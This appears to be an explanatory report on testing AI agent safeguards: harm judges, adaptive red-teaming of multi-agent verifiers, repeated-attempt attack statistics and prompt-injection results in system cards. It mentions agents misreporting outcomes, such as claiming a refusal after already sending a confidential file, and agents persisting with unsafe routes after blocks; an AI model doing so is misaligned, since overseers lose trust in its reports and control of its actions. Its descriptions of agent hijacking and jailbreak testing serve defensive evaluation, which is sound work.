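When an AI agent uses tools, evaluators can check directly what its actions did. Suppose an attacker tries to make an office assistant send a confidential file to an outsider. The assistant may say it refused when it has already sent the file, or say it sent the file when the email failed.

In *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) therefore rank three kinds of evidence by how hard they are to manipulate. Their system first checks the state of the environment, which here means looking for the email in the outsider's inbox. If that doesn't settle the question, it checks the record of the agent's tool calls. A tool call shows what the agent tried to do, but the attempt may have failed. The agent's reply comes last and matters mainly when the reply itself is the harm, such as when it reveals a password.

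Checking the environment can still miss harm. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* compared a judge that inspected the environment with one that read the agent's record. Of 127 harmful cases, both judges caught 66, only the environment judge caught 33, only the record judge caught 10, and neither caught 18.

The environment judge had trouble with a deleted document because it could not determine whether the document had ever existed. It also missed an effect that occurred after its check. In other cases, the agent complied with a harmful instruction without changing the environment. Evaluators can address the first two problems by saving a copy of the environment before the test and checking again later, but the third requires the record of the agent's actions.

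Counting a case as harmful when either judge flagged it caught 86% of the harm, compared with 78% for the environment judge alone and 60% for the record judge alone. But combining the judges also raised more false alarms, with 15 on 86 harmless cases from one of the benchmarks, compared with 6 for the record judge alone.

Feng and colleagues use a different rule to prevent false successes. An AI agent runs each attack and reports the result, and a program must confirm the harm before a reported success counts. The system accepts reported failures without checking, so if the agent missed a successful attack, it would count as a failure and the target would look safer than it is.

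Sometimes the evidence is missing because the test environment crashed or a log was lost. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, treats such a case as unresolved unless other evidence establishes harm. Once its checks have confirmed harm, a later refusal or an attempt to undo the damage does not change the verdict. Evaluators can account for unresolved cases by reporting the attack success rate as a range. If 100 attacks produce 10 confirmed successes, 80 confirmed failures and 10 unresolved cases, the rate is between 10% and 20%.

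## How should a claim that a safety judge is robust be tested and reported?

Even if the scoring judge makes no mistakes, a developer can make a weak verifier look robust by choosing weak attackers, an overly strict setting or a small sample. No official standard for testing multi-agent safety verifiers appears to exist, but government guidance for related systems and the failures of past evaluations suggest what a sound test should include, and in what order.

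### What should evaluators settle before the first attack?

Evaluators should first state a claim that a test could disprove, such as "an outsider who knows the analysts' roles and has 200 tries will get a usable phishing message for fewer than 5% of harmful goals". "The verifier is robust" is too vague for any result to contradict. Evaluators should also specify a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can observe, and what resources the attacker has. Without one, a developer can later dismiss any successful attack as out of scope.

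The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025), a guide to preventing misuse, also begins by advising developers to turn their policies into requirements for their safeguards. It tells them to name the attackers they have in mind and any assumptions they are making.

Next, evaluators should fix the false positive rate (FPR) at which they will compare defences, so that they don't mistake a stricter setting for a better design. They might choose 1% and adjust every defence until it wrongly blocks 1% of the same legitimate requests. A final judge that returns only "allow" or "block" has no threshold to adjust, but evaluators can run it several times on each exchange and vary how many "block" verdicts are needed to block the exchange.

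Estimating a low FPR precisely takes many legitimate requests. Ten false alarms in 1,000 legitimate requests are compatible with a true FPR from 0.5% to 1.8%. One false alarm in 100 gives the same estimate of 1%, but the true FPR could be above 5%.

Evaluators should also compare defences that use the same amount of computation. Thota and colleagues' verifier used about twice as many tokens as the single agent they compared it with. A fairer comparison would run the single agent twice and block if either run flags a problem. If the verifier still had a lower attack success rate (ASR) at the same FPR, its advantage would be less likely to come from extra computation alone.

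### In what order should the attacks come?

Static attacks come first because they take little effort to run and expose faults in the test itself. If they fail against the target model even without a verifier, as they did with GPT-5 Mini on AgentDojo, their failure with a verifier is not evidence that the verifier is robust.

It also matters where the collected attacks came from. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards agency NIST, describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents running on 13 frontier models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A verifier that stops attacks collected from weak systems may therefore never have been tested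 against a strong attack.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) shows that stopping at this stage can be misleading. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested on a version of the AgentDojo benchmark that CAISI had debugged and extended. Red-teamers from CAISI and AISI then developed attacks for that model on a random subset of tasks, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had set aside. Setting tasks aside prevents the opposite error of reporting an attack that works only on the tasks used to develop it.

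After the static baseline, evaluators should attack each component separately, each way of combining the verdicts, and the whole verifier. Component tests help developers find what to repair, but they can't replace a test of the whole, as the results for Twin Agent showed. To test a final judge, evaluators can give it conflicting saved assessments and count how often it overrules a correct warning. If they compare the judge with a simpler rule, such as block-if-any, they should refit the attack to each. Otherwise the simpler rule may look strong only because the attack wasn't designed to beat it.

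The attacker should then receive whatever feedback the threat model allows. A test that tries each prompt only once, like Thota and colleagues', can't measure how much an attacker would learn from refusals. Running the attack once with only refusals visible and once with the analysts' assessments visible would show how much protection depends on keeping those assessments private.

Evaluators should keep raising the attack budget until the attack success rate (ASR) levels off. They could allow 25 tries per goal, then 50, 100 and 200, and stop when doubling the number barely raises the ASR. A long run of failures at the start doesn't count as levelling off, because an attacker can improve suddenly, as Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker did. If the ASR is still rising when the money runs out, they should report that. The attacker model's computing power also matters. In AISI's tests of what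 AI agents can do, raising the limit on computing power changed the results, and an attack search run by an agent could be equally sensitive to such a limit.

Human testers come next because they can find attacks that an automated search misses. Evaluators should tell them as much as the threat model allows, pay them for success and record their hours. If a tester gives up after 40 hours, evaluators must report the result as "more than 40 hours", because leaving out such testers would make the verifier look easier to break than it was.

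After the developer repairs the weaknesses, attackers who know about the repair should try again, because replaying the old attacks shows only whether the repair stops those attacks. The evaluators should then remeasure the false positive rate on legitimate requests that the developer did not use while making the repair. A rule that blocked every sample email would stop the phishing attacks but also block the office manager's lesson.

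When AI agents carry out tasks, a loss of usefulness may not show up in the false positive rate (FPR) alone. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety layer that blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. After each block, the agents kept trying other unsafe routes. This is one study of two open-weight models, but it is a good reason to report how many tasks an agent completes safely and correctly alongside the number of blocked actions.

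### How does success grow with repeated tries?

An ASR of 7.3%, the figure that Thota and colleagues reported for one try per request, may sound low. If every try had an independent 7.3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in k tries would be:

1 − (1 − 0.073)ᵏ

This gives 53% within 10 tries and 90% within 30.

Real tries are not independent, partly because some goals are harder than others. The table shows three ways an average of 7.3% could arise if tries at the same goal are independent.

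| How the successes are spread | Goals achieved in 1 try | Within 10 tries | Within 30 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal: 7.3% chance per try | 7.3% | 53% | 90% |
| A quarter of goals: 29.2% per try; the rest: 0% | 7.3% | 24% | 25% |
| A tenth of goals: 73% per try; the rest: 0% | 7.3% | 10% | 10% |

A single-try test can't distinguish these cases. In the last one, 90% of the goals would be safe from this attack however often the attacker repeated it.

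Published results usually lie between the extremes. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with strong prompt injections. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

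Feedback has the opposite effect because it makes later tries more likely to succeed. For two of the three models Jain and colleagues tested, a calculation based on the first round alone would have predicted no successes.

Evaluators should therefore plot the share of goals achieved against the number of tries. If the attack doesn't use feedback, they can calculate the curve from a fixed set of tries. For a goal with c successes in n tries, the chance that k randomly chosen tries include at least one success is:

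1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The curve shows the average of this value over all goals. If the attack uses feedback, the order of the tries matters, so evaluators have to record the try on which each goal was first achieved and calculate the curve from those records.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, its account of the new model's abilities and risks, illustrates the difference this makes. In tests of the model operating a computer, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. With extended thinking on and no extra safeguards, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All of them came from one scenario, whereas independent successes that were equally likely in every scenario would have affected about nine. Ten attempts chosen at random from the 200 in that scenario would include a success about 55% of the time, while ten from any other scenario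 would include none.

### How much does a perfect record prove?

A verifier that stops every attack in a test may still have a significant ASR. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 trials, p is about 1%. An attacker with a 1% chance of success on each independent try has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

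Rewordings of one request are not independent samples, because a verifier that detects a request for a fake bank message will probably also detect many rewordings of it. Kohli's correction for the effective number of votes on a panel also applies here. It gives n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) effective samples, where n is the total number of trials, m is the number of rewordings per request, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for rewordings of the same request.

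Suppose the 300 trials were ten rewordings of each of 30 requests. With a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth about 55 independent trials, and a perfect record would be compatible with a true rate of about 5%. If all rewordings of a request always had the same outcome, the 300 trials would be worth only 30, and the true rate could be almost 10%. Evaluators can't estimate ρ from a perfect record because the outcomes don't vary, so it is more cautious to count only the 30 requests. If some attacks succeed, evaluators can use models for grouped data, such as AISI's HiBayES.

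These calculations apply only to attacks like those in the test. Three hundred failed attempts by a weak attacker give an upper bound on that attacker's success rate, but a better attacker may succeed on the first try.

### What does a well-stated claim look like?

A developer who had tested a verifier might publish this:

> Our multi-agent verifier is robust to adaptive attacks. It blocked all 300 jailbreaks in our tests.

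Readers can't tell whether the 300 jailbreaks were different requests or rewordings, what the attackers knew, or whether they could try again. They also can't tell how many legitimate requests the verifier blocks. A hypothetical statement about the same verifier could answer these questions:

> In September 2026, version 3 of the verifier wrongly blocked 12 of 1,200 legitimate office requests (an FPR of 1.0%, with a 95% interval of 0.5% to 1.7%) and averaged 1,800 tokens per exchange. Attackers knew the components' roles and instructions but saw only answers and refusals. They pursued 200 different phishing goals, with up to 200 tries at each. They obtained a harmful answer, confirmed by two people, for 3% of the goals on the first try, 11% within 10 tries, 19% within 100 and 20.5% within 200 (95% interval 15% to 27%). With the same budget, an attack adapted to a single judge with the same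 FPR and token use succeeded for 37% of the goals. Ten experienced testers then spent up to 40 hours each on the verifier, and six broke it, the fastest in five hours. The tests did not cover prompt injection, requests spread over several accounts, or attackers with access to the models' weights.

The second statement makes the verifier look worse, since one goal in five was achievable. But it lets an operator compare the verifier with a cheaper alternative and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The curve had almost levelled off by 200 tries, so a somewhat larger budget for the same attack would probably not change the result by much.

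### How does published research compare with this standard?

Few researchers seem to attack their own verification systems. In an August 2026 survey of 38 studies on ways to specify, check and enforce safe behaviour in AI agents, Dantas and colleagues conclude that adversarial tests of the complete process, from writing the safety rules to enforcing them, are "systematically absent".

Only one of the seven verification and enforcement systems they compared in detail had an explicit adversarial evaluation. That system, LlamaFirewall, is a set of safeguards from Meta that reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo by 90%, to 1.75%. AgentDojo's standard attack is static, so even this evaluation may not count as adversarial.

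The survey excludes safeguards for chatbots that do not plan actions, so it doesn't measure how often developers of multi-agent safety verifiers test against attackers. A single reviewer selected the studies, although three authors later checked the selection by repeating the search. Dantas and colleagues assessed nine main claims from the wider field. They gave seven the lowest certainty rating and found that no independent multi-site study had replicated any of the nine.

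### What does official guidance recommend?

AISI's guidance has five steps. Developers state their requirements, list their safeguards, collect evidence that the safeguards work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The evidence can come from static tests, automated attacks, or human attacks on the whole system or on individual components. AISI considers it important that outsiders gather or assess the evidence.

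The steps concern preventing misuse, so a developer could apparently complete them with a verifier that blocked far too many legitimate requests. They also let the developer choose the false positive rate, sample size and attack budget.

For agent hijacking, CAISI recommends using attacks developed for the system under test, making repeated attempts, and reporting results separately for each harmful task. In one experiment, CAISI tried to make an agent carry out five harmful tasks. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If each task had a 57% chance on every attempt, 25 attempts would almost certainly have achieved them all, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. The tasks also differed in severity, from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting a user's files, and an average doesn't show which of them the attacker can achieve.

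This guidance is still developing. In January 2026, NIST used the Federal Register (2026) to ask for information about securing AI agents.

### How do system cards report repeated attempts?

Anthropic's 2026 system cards follow several of these recommendations. The February card for Claude Opus 4.6 broke down results by number of attempts, type of task, and whether safeguards were used. Any one of these results would be misleading alone, because they varied widely. According to VentureBeat, a prompt injection attack failed in all 200 attempts when the model was writing code in a restricted environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

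The Opus 5 card gives results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts on one benchmark. The chance of a successful attack was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores are not comparable, because that model was a target in the contest that supplied the attacks.

For other tests, the card lists both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The two measures can move in opposite directions. In coding tests of Claude Mythos 5, adding a safeguard lowered the success rate per attempt from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of affected scenarios rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. With so few scenarios and successes, the increase is more likely due to chance than to the safeguard helping the attacker.

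Anthropic states its threat model and calls it "deliberately permissive", because the attacker could practise on the test scenarios and make many attempts. The coding test was less demanding in one respect, because the attacker had practised on earlier models before Anthropic transferred it to the new ones, so it may have missed weaknesses specific to Opus 5. When Anthropic published the card, it was still setting up a programme to pay outsiders for successful attacks on Opus 5.

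The card also reports Anthropic's test of attacks by professional red-teamers in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 when it ran with auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, goes well beyond this result. If the scenarios are treated as independent samples, no successes in 129 is compatible with attackers succeeding in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios.

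The Opus 5 result also provides little evidence about auto mode, because attacks succeeded in only 11 of the 129 scenarios even without safeguards. The results for other models are more informative. Auto mode reduced the number of scenarios in which attacks succeeded from 71 to 0 for Mythos 5, and from 81 to 1 for Opus 4.8.

Auto mode has two layers, one checking the data that the model reads and the other checking the actions it proposes. Anthropic designed them this way "so that the two layers fail independently". There is good reason to expect their errors to be less correlated because they check different things, but the published results can't confirm independence. To show it, Anthropic would need to report how often each layer misses an attack alone and how often both miss the same one. Anthropic also doesn't report a false positive rate alongside these results or state whether the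 red-teamers could adapt their attacks to auto mode.

### If every defence eventually fails, what can a test tell an operator?

One objection to adaptive testing is that an attacker with unlimited time will defeat any defence. There is some evidence for this. Participants in the contest that CAISI analysed broke all 13 models at least once, and AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. If every defence is certain to fail, the test can't help an operator choose between them.

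But the effort required to break a defence varies greatly, and evaluators can measure it. In the contest, CAISI found that the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models. AISI found that the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse increased 40-fold between two models released six months apart. A speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that the latest models from some providers took around 30 minutes to jailbreak, and those from others around five hours. The speaker attributed the improvement mainly to developers' effort and investment rather than to more capable models.

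*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) explains how a developer could use such measurements to decide whether to release an AI assistant. Its example is a novice with less than $30,000 who wants to cause large-scale harm. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and red-teamers try to get the assistant to answer them. The developer records how many requests each red-teamer gets answered in a given amount of time. A partly useful answer counts as a fraction of a full one.

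Some safeguards are easier to test separately. For example, banning red-teamers' accounts would keep interrupting their search for weaknesses, so the developer instead tells them when they would have been banned and adds the time needed to get a new account. A different group of red-teamers measures that time.

The developer then estimates how much time the assistant would save a novice, how much of that saving the safeguards would cancel out, and how long novices would be willing to persist. Together, these estimates indicate how much harm the release would add. Clymer and colleagues propose releasing the assistant only if the added harm is below a threshold set in advance. The developer would continue testing after the release and respond before the estimate crossed the threshold. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) presents this as one possible way to connect test results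 with release decisions.

The method answers the objection in principle, but its result depends on uncertain estimates of things that are hard to observe, such as how long a determined criminal would keep trying. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer and take some of the inputs to their risk model from expert surveys.

The first successful attack can also take much more time than later ones. Suppose a fraudster needs ten hours to get past a verifier, and each phishing campaign written by the assistant saves six hours of work. A single campaign isn't worth the effort. But if the same method works for 50 campaigns, it takes only 12 minutes per campaign. If the fraudster publishes the method, other people may need almost no time to use it. Clymer and colleagues therefore include rewards for people who report jailbreaks, purchases of jailbreaks from black markets, and daily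 updates to the safeguards. An operator of a multi-agent safety verifier would need to know how long a successful attack keeps working, as well as how long it took to find.

Better tools can also reduce the effort an attack takes. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for attacking the best-defended systems, so a figure based on the hours human experts needed can quickly become outdated. A claim about attack effort should state when the test took place and what tools the attackers had, and the operator should repeat the test when better tools appear.
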